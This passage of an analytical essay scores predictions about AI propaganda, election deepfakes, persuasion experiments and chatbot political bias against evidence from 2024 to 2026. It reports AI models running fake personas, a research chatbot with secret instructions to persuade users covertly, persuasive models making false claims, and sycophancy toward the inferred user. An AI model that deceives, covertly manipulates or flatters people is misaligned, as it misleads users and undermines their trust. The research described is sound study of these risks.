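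The rest of her scenario has much less support. An operation that can fool an editor can't necessarily convince millions of people that most of their neighbours hold a particular opinion. That would take thousands of accounts with histories, followers and different habits, and platforms look for coordination between accounts as well as for strange writing. People have become more suspicious of images and videos, but most still treat strangers online as human.

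### How much of the conversation is fake

Claim 3, on AI astroturfing, is about this kind of mass influence. To meet the claim's test, AI astroturfing must account for at least a quarter of all views of political posts on both Twitter and Reddit.

In April 2025, Anthropic reported that a commercial influence service had used its model Claude to help run more than 100 fake personas on Twitter and Facebook. Claude wrote comments for them and decided when each account should comment on, like or share a real person's post. This is the kind of boosting Kokotajlo described, and it goes beyond the CSET tests, where GPT-3 only wrote text. Anthropic found that the personas had interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but that none of their content had gone viral.

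A hundred accounts are far too few to generate a quarter of the views on a large platform. But adding up all the known operations wouldn't settle the claim, because undetected operations might make up most of the total. Ten known cases would imply about 20 operations if investigators catch half of them, but about 200 if they catch one in twenty. Nobody knows the catch rate, and it probably differs between careless and careful operators.

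### The elections of 2024

The 2024 elections were the first real test of claims about AI in campaigns. Before the New Hampshire primary, voters received automated phone calls in an AI imitation of President Biden's voice, and many officials and journalists expected worse. By December, Tuquero (2024) was explaining in *Not the AI election* why AI had not defined the campaign. The fact-checking site PolitiFact later judged that people who spread false claims that year had still relied largely on older methods, such as staged images and real images presented misleadingly.

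Reviews of other evidence came to similar conclusions. The Knight First Amendment Institute published an analysis of 78 election deepfakes, which are realistic images, audio or video made or altered with AI. About half were not meant to deceive anyone. For example, a California candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a cloned voice to read his typed messages to voters. VICE reported that the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, had found almost no evidence that AI affected that year's European elections.

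Some campaigns used AI openly. According to the Social Science Research Council, the campaigns of three candidates for US president, Francis Suarez, Dean Phillips and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., offered voters a chatbot that played the candidate. OpenAI suspended the Phillips and Kennedy chatbots, though Kennedy's returned with a different supplier. Shamaine Daniels, a candidate in Pennsylvania, used a fully synthetic caller to phone voters. None of the four won, but all got plenty of press coverage. NPR (2024) reported that Indonesia's Golkar party used AI to make the dictator Suharto, who died in 2008, appear to endorse its candidates.

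These findings count against the common fear that deepfakes would decide the election, which Kokotajlo had not predicted. In his scenario, campaigns use AI to write headlines and paragraphs and to find out which ones work. A fundraising email looks the same whether a chatbot or a junior staff member drafted it, so a review of deepfakes would miss most of this activity. Brookings, a think tank, collected examples of AI in the 2024 campaign, including a voter pamphlet reportedly drafted with a language model, and described the available evidence as glimpses.

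Even so, campaigns and other political actors probably did not use generative AI heavily in 2024. PolitiFact cites a November 2025 study which found that they were wary of it because they feared a bad reaction from the press and the public. Campaigns that are nervous about using a chatbot's draft are unlikely to start a research programme to train their own persuasive models, which is what claims 5 and 6 describe.

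### The 2026 midterms

Campaigns became much less cautious two years later. The Wesleyan Media Project, a group of political scientists who track election advertising, began counting ads made or altered with AI. The first three rows below show its counts, as reported in its own *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* and *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), and in Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026). The last row is from Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026), which uses figures from the journalism institute Poynter.

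| Count | AI ads found | Spending on them | Share from Republican sponsors | Share without an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May 2026 | 33 | About $20 million | 70% | 52% |
| Early September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% | 69% |
| 11 October 2026 | 220 | Over $137 million | 81% | Over 70% |
| After the election | Not given | $187 million | 90% | Not given |

For the whole 2024 cycle, the Wesleyan group had found less than $50,000 of spending on ads that used AI. Part of the increase may come from looking harder, because a coder who expects AI is more likely to notice it. But better searching could hardly explain a rise from less than $50,000 to $187 million, and the 2026 figure is probably too low. The researchers found ads through news reports, AI disclaimers and their own monitoring, so they missed any ad in which the AI was neither obvious nor disclosed. The spending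 figures are estimates from AdImpact, a company that tracks advertising.

Most of the money paid for showing the ads, not making them. The total also includes very different uses of AI. According to Rogelberg, an ad could qualify because AI supplied a stock shot of a handshake or because AI imitated the opponent. In the Texas Senate race, the Republican Ken Paxton ran an ad in which an AI-made version of the Democrat James Talarico wrote in a Bible with a crayon and gave an invented speech about God and gender.

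AI ads were also a small share of campaign advertising, at least early on. In May, the Wesleyan researchers estimated total ad spending in the cycle at nearly $2 billion, so the AI ads they had found made up roughly 1 percent of it. Travis Ridout, one of the group's directors, thinks Republicans used AI ads first because their leaders had supported AI and their voters were less likely to object.

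Campaigns used AI for more than video. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* describes candidates who used it to personalise their contact with voters, and FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* notes that more than half of campaign consultants say they use AI regularly. This supports the general idea that AI would become a normal campaign tool, though it came too late for the presidential election in Kokotajlo's story.

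The results give little reason to think that the ads won the election. Republicans paid for most of them and then suffered heavy losses, and Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won his race. But this evidence is too weak to support the headline of Javaid (2026), *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. A president's party usually loses ground in midterm elections, and Republicans might have done worse without the ads. The results don't show how Texas, for example, would have voted if Paxton hadn't run the ad.

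AI propaganda also grew somewhat differently than Kokotajlo had described. *What 2026 looks like* describes mainly text propaganda, while most of the known AI propaganda of 2026 consisted of videos that identifiable campaigns and political groups broadcast publicly. The story also omits some of the harm people now worry about. The law professor Nathaniel Persily told Axios for *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that the main danger was dishonest people dismissing real recordings as fake, rather than people believing fakes.

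### Patchwork rules

Claim 8 is the most accurate of the propaganda claims, even in its use of the word "patchwork". Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, used the same word to describe the state laws that left many AI ads in the midterms unlabeled.

Ten days before the election, Dale Leal (2026) noted in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that the United States has no general federal rule on AI in political ads. The Federal Communications Commission banned AI-generated voices in robocalls after the New Hampshire incident, but a campaign that imitates its opponent's voice on television faces no equivalent federal ban, which is the kind of gap Kokotajlo had in mind.

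State legislatures have been much busier. Tuquero counted 16 states with laws on AI in elections by the end of 2024. By June 2026, more than 30 states had them, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, a guide from the law firm Wiley. Most of these laws require a visible or audible label on deepfakes. Colorado and Washington also require a label in the file's metadata, and some states ban certain deepfakes.

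Texas bans deceptive election deepfakes only in the last 30 days before a vote. Governor Greg Abbott posted an altered image of Talarico well outside that window, on 9 June, nearly five months before the election. A bill to require labels on AI political ads passed the Texas House but stalled in the Senate.

Platform rules are also uneven. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that a parody channel's video of politicians as babies carried YouTube's label for synthetic content. But a sophisticated fake video that Senator John Cornyn posted to attack a rival as a "show dog" had no disclosure.

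Other countries have chosen different limits. South Korea bans election deepfakes for 90 days before a vote. China has required labels on all kinds of AI-generated content since September 2025. The European Union's AI Act requires anyone who publishes a deepfake to disclose it, and set August 2026 as the start date. It also requires disclosure of AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper can therefore publish an AI-written political article without a label if an editor has checked it.

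Enforcement is harder to judge. More than 70 percent of the AI ads in the October count had no disclaimer, but many of them weren't legally required to have one. Oregon does have a disclosure law, and OPB (2026), the state's public broadcaster, reported that officials were investigating Jonathan Lockwood, who had posted a series of AI videos during a failed run for Congress. His case was a test of the law, which was then two years old.

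In August 2025, a federal judge struck down two California laws on election deepfakes. One required large platforms to remove or label them, which conflicted with the federal law that protects platforms from liability for users' posts. The other restricted their distribution, and the judge found that it violated the right to free speech. Kokotajlo expected weak enforcement but did not mention constitutional law, which may be a more lasting obstacle in the United States than a lack of effort.

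### When missing evidence counts

Successful covert propaganda leaves little public evidence, so the known cases are a biased sample. DCWeekly, for example, was exposed partly because its operators left some of their instructions to the model in published articles. A more careful operator with the same software might still be unknown.

AI companies can also see only what happens on their own services, so a state that runs a downloaded model on its own computers doesn't appear in their threat reports. In 2021, CSET thought a government would find training and running such a system harder than using one, but could almost certainly do it. Downloadable models have since removed most of the difficulty.

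The evidence can also overstate the growth of AI propaganda. The number of detected operations rises when a company hires more investigators, even if the number of operations stays the same. A firm that sells propaganda tools has reason to exaggerate their abilities, and security companies have reason to make threats sound serious.

Whether a lack of evidence counts against a claim depends on how many people would have to keep the secret and whether they have any reason to. Claim 3 can't be scored because the platforms hold the data that would settle it. Known operations suggest that the share of views was far below a quarter, but that leaves out any operations that stayed hidden.

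Claim 5 can't be scored for a similar reason. It would be true if one supplier had trained a model on poll results for a couple of campaigns in 2024. The supplier would have had good reason to hide the method from competitors, and a handful of people could have kept it secret.

Claim 6 is true only if both presidential campaigns, or at least ten congressional campaigns, did the same thing. That would have involved many staff members, consultants and polling firms, some of whom sell their services by describing past successes, and they have had two years to talk about it. They may all have kept quiet, but a practice this common would probably have come to light, so the claim counts as a miss rather than as unscoreable.

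### Scores for the propaganda claims

Barnes's predictions are not among the twenty claims and are not scored. Claim 7, on whether AI propaganda became more powerful, depends on experiments that measure changes in opinion.

| No. | Claim | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Russia and other states use language models to write online propaganda | 2 | OpenAI documented Russian, Chinese and Iranian operations in May 2024 |
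| 2 | Language models let these states cheaply produce far more propaganda | 1 | DCWeekly's output grew after it adopted AI, but its staffing and costs are unknown |
| 3 | AI astroturfing boosts much of the political content on Twitter and Reddit | Unscoreable | Only the platforms could measure the share of views |
| 4 | Campaigns use AI to write and test persuasive content | 1 | Presidential campaigns used AI-written content before the 2024 election, but none is known to have confirmed using AI to test it |
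| 5 | Some campaigns train models on measured changes of opinion | Unscoreable | One supplier could have done this in secret |
| 6 | Campaigns do this a lot | 0 | A practice this common would have left traces |
| 8 | Countries regulate AI propaganda, but the rules are a patchwork | 2 | The United States, South Korea, China and the EU have binding rules that cover different things |

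## Whether AI changes political opinions

States and campaigns clearly used AI, but that doesn't prove it changed anyone's mind. In the scenario *What 2026 looks like*, AI propaganda does change people's minds, and by 2026 it has improved "surprisingly fast".

Claim 7 covers only the direction of that improvement. Judging its speed requires a number, such as the doubling in Kokotajlo's comment under *Risks from AI persuasion*. In his example, each hour of slanted content per week moved a person 2 percentile points along the ideological spectrum in 2020, and would move them 4 with the latest AI tools.

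Together with the story's 2024 chapter, this gives three statements to test besides claim 7:

- **A. Content tuned on opinion data shifts its audience's views.** An experiment must show that the tuning makes content more persuasive, and there must be evidence that tuned content moved a real audience by the end of 2024.
- **B. Chatbots nudge their users' beliefs.** People who use a chatbot for their own purposes must move measurably toward the side it favours, and there must be evidence of this for a chatbot that was open to the public in 2024.
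- **C. Content made with AI has twice the effect of 2020 content.** The comparison must be between content of the same kind, with AI from 2025 or 2026.

All three have scores, but the total for the twenty claims excludes them because A and B overlap with claims 5 and 11, and C comes from a comment rather than the story.

### How a persuasion experiment works

Researchers ask people how far they agree with a statement, such as a proposal to raise the minimum wage. They then assign each person at random to a treatment group, which gets the persuasive material, or to a control group, which does something unrelated. Afterwards they ask both groups again. The persuasion effect is

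average opinion in the treatment group − average opinion in the control group.

If average agreement ends at 52 out of 100 in the treatment group and 42 in the control group, the effect is 10 points. People were assigned to the groups at random, so a news story that sways everyone raises both averages by about the same amount, and its effect cancels out when the two are compared.

Researchers measure changes in opinion in different units, which are easy to mix up. Some report points on a scale of agreement from 0 to 100. Others report the percentage of people who support a policy, which changes only when someone starts or stops supporting it. Others use standard deviations, a measure of how widely opinions are spread, to combine questions with different scales. Researchers usually add a 95 percent confidence interval, the range of effects that fits the data reasonably well. If the range includes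 zero, there may be no effect.

Outside an experiment, the average effect on a population is roughly

share of people reached × average effect on the people reached.

Most experiments measure only the second number, because they pay people to read the message or have the conversation.

### What one conversation can do

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, run between December 2024 and May 2025, with 76,977 British participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The researchers instructed each model to argue for a particular position, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes.

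Some participants read a 200-word argument written by the model instead of talking to it. Conversations were more persuasive than these written arguments, by 41 percent for GPT-4o and 52 percent for GPT-4.5. The arguments shifted opinions by about 7 points and the conversations by about 10. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained.

The models persuaded mainly by supplying many facts, or what looked like facts. Telling them to concentrate on information was 27 percent more effective than simply telling them to be persuasive, while some techniques from the psychology of persuasion were less effective than that simple instruction. But accuracy fell as persuasion rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

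The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that has to produce 25 claims in nine minutes probably makes false ones because it runs out of good ones.

Personal details about the participant added surprisingly little, less than half a point on average. Kokotajlo had assumed in his comment that AI would strengthen propaganda partly by customising it for each recipient.

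Hause Lin and colleagues published a companion study on voters in *Nature* (2025), covering the 2024 US presidential race and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The study included 12 models, according to *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026). King's College London concluded from it that a brief chat with a bot can shift voters' preferences more effectively than a professional campaign video. However, Lin's team took its figures for campaign ads from older experiments with other participants, and Chen and colleagues warn that such figures may not carry over to other settings.

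A change of opinion may also not lead to action. So Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on issues from nuclear disarmament to animal welfare. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. A persuasive chat with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

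In the second experiment, the fact-heavy approach was the best at changing opinions but the worst of eight at getting people to sign a petition. The extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported the cause. A campaign could therefore benefit from AI without changing anyone's mind, a possibility missing from Kokotajlo's story. But signing a petition takes almost no effort, and these participants were paid to talk.

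### Training on changes of opinion

The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues included a version of the opinion-based training in Kokotajlo's story. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations, using participants' opinions before and after, to predict how far a reply would shift a participant's opinion. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the second model picked the one it rated most persuasive.

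This added 2.3 points to the effect of two open Llama models. The smaller one's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter. Training the Llama models to imitate the roughly 9,000 most successful conversations produced no clear gain.

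The method works, at least in a survey, and a rich organisation could take it much further. Barnes calculated in 2021 that $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations with people who then report their opinions. The researchers used about one five-hundredth of that number. They also selected among the chatbot's replies without changing the chatbot, whereas the companies in the story train the model directly.

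A company that wanted to train an AI to change ordinary users' opinions would first have to find out what those users think. Survey participants are paid to report their opinions, but ordinary users are not. Kokotajlo told Collier that it would be a substantial technical problem to measure whether a user is really being influenced and use the result as a training signal.

Nobody has shown that content tuned in this way moved a real audience in 2024, or since. Statement A therefore gets a 1.

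### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

In all of these experiments, the researchers arranged the political conversations. Statement B, however, is about people whose opinions shift while they use a chatbot for something else, such as planning a trip or fixing a spreadsheet. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this kind of stealth persuasion, in which the chatbot does not reveal its aim, in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

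The researchers built their own chatbot service, with web search, voice and file uploads like the commercial ones. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2, with Claude Sonnet 5 as an option for harder tasks. They emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. Participants who already used a chatbot could ask it to summarize their preferences and transfer the summary to the new service. Everyone then used the service for about four weeks to get familiar with it before the experiment began.

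The topic was universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. The researchers picked it to give persuasion a good chance of working. Few Americans have firm views on it, and it fits into conversations about jobs, money or automation, which are much more common than ones about abortion or immigration.

In August 2026 they divided 3,160 participants at random into three groups:

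| Group | People | During the eight weeks | In the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1,106 | An ordinary chatbot | A chat about autumn |
| Stealth | 1,422 | A chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their view of basic income | A chat about autumn |
| Single conversation | 632 | An ordinary chatbot | One openly persuasive chat against their view of basic income |

The chatbot had secret instructions to watch for a natural opening, explain what a basic income is, and add one or two sentences for or against it. It could do this only once per conversation, and not at all if no opening came. A separate model checked the insertions and removed closing paragraphs in which the subject seemed forced. Participants received $4 for every week in which they had at least ten conversations.

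These were the results, with 95 percent intervals in brackets:

| Measure | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion of basic income, in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The second row, a calculation the researchers added after seeing the data, treats the $1,500 proposal as if it were on a ballot and counts neutral answers as votes against it. The stealth effect in the first row narrowly passed the one-sided test they had registered in advance. The shift in votes could easily be zero, but it could also be 3 points, enough to decide a close election. It is fair to describe this as "little effect", but claiming there was none would go too far.

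#### Why the effect was so small

This was partly because basic income seldom came up. Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to see the chatbot mention it, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to all three groups' daily news digest and gave them a list of suggested topics about money and the economy. By the end, 60 percent of the stealth group had seen a mention, though the chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4 percent of their conversations.

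A mention wasn't always an argument, either. Among people who completed the final survey, being in the stealth group raised the chance of ever receiving an argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that share gives the approximate effect on the people who did receive one:

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations.

This is less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so something else must have weakened the message as well. Length is a likely reason, since the sentences that named basic income came to about 54 words in a typical stealth conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Repetition didn't make up for the shorter message. People whose earlier chats had offered the most openings later had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose chats had offered the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. Weekly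 surveys showed no sign that the effect built up gradually.

The timing of the measurements also favoured the open conversation. Its participants answered the questions immediately afterwards, while someone in the stealth group might have last seen the subject weeks before. Among people who had an opportunity for stealth persuasion within 24 hours of the survey, the average stealth effect was about 0.10. This figure is less reliable because membership of this subgroup depended on the participants' own habits.

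If the effect of the open conversation faded as quickly as that of the earlier GPT-4o conversations in Britain, roughly 0.14 standard deviations would remain after a month, still four times the stealth effect. The researchers had planned to measure fading with a second survey four weeks later, but dropped it because the initial stealth effect was so small.

The chatbot's secrecy doesn't seem to have been the problem. In July, before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. It had hidden instructions to present social media as good for mental health to half of them, and it gave the rest a balanced account. The hidden slant moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations. The effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks and had almost gone after about nine. The chatbot hid its aim in both trials, but in July the researchers made sure that the subject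 came up and that people spent time on it.

#### What a company could do differently

The stealth group was slightly more likely to call the service biased and to think it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. However, they sent about as many messages as the other groups and trusted the service about as much. A company that did this would risk losing some customers to gain about one vote in a hundred. The study may overstate that risk, because participants had agreed to a study that might show them persuasive material, which would make people more suspicious.

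A determined company could also do more than the researchers, who changed the chatbot's instructions but didn't train it to persuade, and who covered only one subject. The company could instead give its chatbot what Kokotajlo, speaking to Collier, called "a very slight tilt".

A general political tilt would have more chances to show up in conversations than a push for one policy. Anthropic found that about 5.75 percent of a sample of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 touched on politics, public policy or social issues, while the experimental chatbot mentioned basic income in 3.4 percent of its conversations. But as Velez and colleagues point out, outsiders can also detect a tilt across many subjects more easily, by asking the chatbot the same questions over time and comparing its answers.

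Statement B gets a 1. A chatbot shifted its users' views in conditions close to ordinary use, but the shift was small, happened in 2026, and was on a service built for research. The score does not cover whether any company has tried this with a public chatbot.

### How fast persuasion is improving

Claim 7 is easier to settle. In the same British experiment, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 8.6 points and the March 2025 version by 11.8. The two versions are probably the same size, so the gain likely came from OpenAI's later training. Hackenburg and colleagues would expect about the same gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

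Newer models aren't always much more persuasive. Grok 3, released in 2025, probably took more than ten times as much computing power as GPT-4o, but its effect was only 9.1 points. Chen and colleagues did find progress, however. An earlier study with the older Claude 3.5 had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion, while all four 2025 models in their first experiment were more persuasive than a campaign ad. The claim meets its test and gets a 2.

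Progress alone would not satisfy Statement C. The finding that a conversation is 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a written message shows how much conversation adds to text, since the same AI produced both. It would mean the same if a person had produced both, so it is not evidence that AI is about halfway to doubling the effect of propaganda.

It also doesn't account for time, whereas Kokotajlo counted the effect per weekly hour. The average conversation took nine minutes and moved people about 10 points. A 200-word message takes about a minute to read and moved them about 7 points, so it had a much larger effect per minute.

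Chen and colleagues came closer, since they compared chatbots with ads made by people. In August 2025 they showed some American participants a short video ad in favour of letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees reserved for state residents, while others talked with a chatbot that argued for the same policy. The ad raised support by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots by 20.3, or 1.5 times as much.

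The chatbots raised opposition to a minimum wage increase by 13.6 points, more than double the estimated 5.9 points for a video ad. The ad's effect had to be estimated because a technical fault meant that the people who were supposed to see it got a blank page. The researchers instead took a result from an earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the two groups of participants. Before the adjustment, the ad's effect was 9.7 points, which would make the chatbots only 1.4 times as persuasive. The study also compared different kinds of content, a seven-turn chat and a video of less than a minute, whereas Kokotajlo compared content of the same kind.

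The DCWeekly study made a like-for-like comparison and found that the site's articles stayed about as persuasive as before, which suggests a ratio near 1. But it covered only one website, which used a model from 2023.

A proper test would start with a sample of articles, ads and posts from 2020. People who make such content for a living would produce new versions with current AI tools, on the same subjects and at the same length. Researchers would then assign participants at random to the old or new versions, or to neither, for the same number of hours a week over several months, and measure where they stood politically before and after. Statement C is true if

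effect of the new versions / effect of the old versions ≥ 2.

The experiment would have to be very large, because ordinary political content has small effects, and the ratio of two small, uncertain numbers is very uncertain. For example, if the old content moves people by 1 point, give or take 1, almost any ratio is possible. Kokotajlo also included the recommendation algorithms that decide who sees what, and only the platforms could test those. Nobody has run anything like this experiment, so the statement can't be scored.

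### Barnes's three persuaders

In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes defined three levels of AI persuasion and gave a probability for each. A system reaches a level only if it has the effect that defines that level on about half of the people who try it.

| Name | What happens to the person | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuasion | They know that the AI may lie and show them fake videos. They talk to it for as long as they like, and for the next few days they trust it more than any other source. | 15% |
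| Companion bot | After some months with an AI persona made for them, they have an emotional bond with it. It affects their opinions as much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner would, and its maker controls which opinions it conveys. | 30% |
| Assistant bot | They turn to a personal assistant for advice and expect it to be more reliable than their friends on things they can't check. They let it filter their news, and find it hard to switch to another product. | 30% |

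Each of these probabilities is the chance that the system becomes technically possible, given about $100 million of extra effort, at least a year before AI can do long-horizon strategic planning. They are not probabilities for 2026. She defined such planning as making general plans that involve several fields and run over months, as a chief executive does. A system that somebody could have built but didn't would still count. She also called the probabilities "very made-up numbers". Because a forecast of 15 or 30 percent is hard to fault whatever happens, it is more useful to ask how close existing evidence comes to each definition.

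The evidence does not come close to showing highly competent persuasion. The open conversation about basic income shifted the hypothetical vote by 21 points, but participants thought that chatbot was much more biased than the one that chatted about autumn, and rated it lower overall. They evidently accepted some of its arguments without coming to trust it. No published experiment has used the talking avatar and faked evidence that Barnes imagined.

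There is even less evidence about the companion bot. Participants in the basic income study used their chatbot for about three months, which is long enough, but it was an assistant that occasionally mentioned a policy rather than a companion. Nobody seems to have randomly assigned people to an opinionated AI companion and then tracked their politics. Some people do become attached to chatbots, but that doesn't show that half of all people would, or that they would adopt the chatbot's opinions.

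Of the 2021 scenarios, the assistant bot is the closest to reality. Voters in the field experiment rated their trust in the new service at 3.27 out of 5 early on and at 3.42 a few weeks later, which was higher than their trust in AI generally. But they had been willing to take their preferences to an unfamiliar service for a small payment, so they weren't very attached to their previous product. Requests for advice on how to vote made up only about 0.01 percent of the American conversations with Claude in Anthropic's sample. A leader who asks an assistant about policy every day would give it far more chances to influence their opinions than these voters did.

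Barnes expected short conversations with an untrusted machine to have little effect, and months of contact to have much more. Experiments have so far found the opposite, but they are not a full test of her predictions. Two sentences inserted into a chat about household budgets are a poor substitute for the influence of an opinionated spouse. Her doubts about short conversations also concerned important changes in behavior, and signing a petition is hardly one. But she underestimated how readily people would change a stated opinion after a short conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot.

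### Scores for the persuasion claims

| No. | Claim | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | AI propaganda keeps getting more powerful | 2 | A 2025 version of GPT-4o changed opinions more than the 2024 version in the same experiment |
| A | Content tuned on opinion data shifts its audience's views | 1 | Choosing replies by their predicted effect made chatbots more persuasive, but only in paid surveys |
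| B | Chatbots nudge their users' beliefs | 1 | A research chatbot moved voters very slightly in 2026, and nothing similar is known for a public chatbot in 2024 |
| C | Content made with AI has twice the effect of 2020 content | Unscoreable | No experiment has compared the same kind of content from both periods |

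## What chatbots say about politics and who decides it

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told the chatbots which side to take. Commercial chatbots can lean to one side without being told to, because of the text they learned from. A company can also slant its chatbot on purpose, either in training or through the system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before every conversation. The company can go further and reward the chatbot in training for changing users' minds. A chatbot's answers to political questions can reveal a slant, but they don't show whether anyone intended it, and they are poor evidence of what the company rewarded in training.

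In *What 2026 looks like*, hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots in 2026, and some ask for political opinions. That number was too low: Kokotajlo told Collier that it is already in the billions. Politics is a small part of what they discuss, about 6 percent of American conversations in Anthropic's sample. Nearly half of Americans get news from AI at least now and then, but few turn to it for help with politics itself, according to a March survey cited by Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*

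### How far the answers lean

Schaul's article was mainly about a test that the *Washington Post* had run on six models. They answered 30 political questions, which researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford had written to resemble what people might really ask, in at most 30 words each. A reporter marked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The newspaper also asked every question five times, and the results stayed fairly stable. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the share of answers that gave only the left's arguments:

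| Model | Maker | Only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, a Chinese company | 70% |
| Arya | Gab, a right-wing social network | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 7% |

OpenAI told the *Post* that it could not replicate the findings. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on LessWrong, did replicate them, but only under the newspaper's own conditions. Its author repeated the test on two of the models and then removed the restrictions one at a time. These are the shares of answers with only left-leaning arguments:

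| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The newspaper's instructions | About 80% | 38% |
| No word limit | 62% | 17% |
| No instructions at all | 34% | 9% |
| No instructions and no fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

A question counted as fringe unless at least 30 percent of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30 percent of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This rule excluded, for example, a question about whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. The newspaper told the chatbots not to give "the essay" a title, and even that wording seemed to make answers more one-sided, perhaps because essays usually argue for something.

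A chatbot could mention both sides and still favour one, however, for example by listing arguments for and against every tax but always recommending the tax. The author looked for such preferences in the answers to the remaining questions and found that 73 percent of GPT-5.5's answers favoured the left at least slightly, compared with 30 percent of Claude's. Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored the answers, which is a weakness, although the author checked samples by hand. The *Post* exaggerated how one-sided ChatGPT is in ordinary use, but it was right that ChatGPT leans left.

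In October 2025, OpenAI published results from its own test of political bias, which used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, some neutral and some politically loaded. It looked for five faults, including giving personal political opinions, covering only one side and dismissing the user's view. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed 30 percent less bias than their predecessors, and that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed any sign of political bias. Most of ChatGPT's answers to users had nothing to do with politics. If political conversations are as common on ChatGPT as on Claude, the rate among political answers could be up to 17 times higher, which would still be under 0.2 percent. This figure differs from the newspaper's 80 percent mostly because the two tests counted different things as bias.

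A month later, Anthropic published a test that used pairs of prompts, such as a request for an essay supporting a policy and a request for one opposing it. A model scored well if it helped both sides equally. Over 1,350 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95, GPT-5 scored 89 and Llama 4 scored 66. A chatbot can pass this test and still favour one side, so the test is better at measuring whether conservatives and liberals get equal service than at measuring what a chatbot recommends when a user has no view.

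The researchers who wrote the *Post*'s questions had earlier asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge answers from 24 models. On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, according to Stanford's business school. People also preferred neutral answers to ones that matched their own party. If paying customers share that preference, companies have a commercial reason to reduce the slant, whatever their employees believe.

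### Answers that depend on who asks

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, found that a chatbot's political position depends heavily on what users say about themselves. The tests above all rely on the assumption that a chatbot has one position to measure. Törnberg and Schimmel gave six models multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center, which had already recorded how Democrats and Republicans answered. For each question, they calculated the Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and each party's, which is roughly how much change is needed to turn one set of answers into the other, counting both how many answers must move and how far.

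On the 500 questions that divided the parties most, the models were closer to the Democrats 70 to 77 percent of the time. When the request began with "As a conservative Republican", that share fell to between 14 and 43 percent, depending on the model. When the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat, it rose to between 85 and 93 percent. The rise was smaller than the fall partly because a model that starts at 75 percent can gain only 25 points.

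Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models which answer the user wanted to hear. When the user had given no identity, the models chose the Democratic answer 75 percent of the time. In a separate check, the models nearly always described this user as a researcher, pollster or academic. Törnberg and Schimmel therefore think that part of the measured slant is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell people what they want to hear, though they accept that the models do lean left by default.

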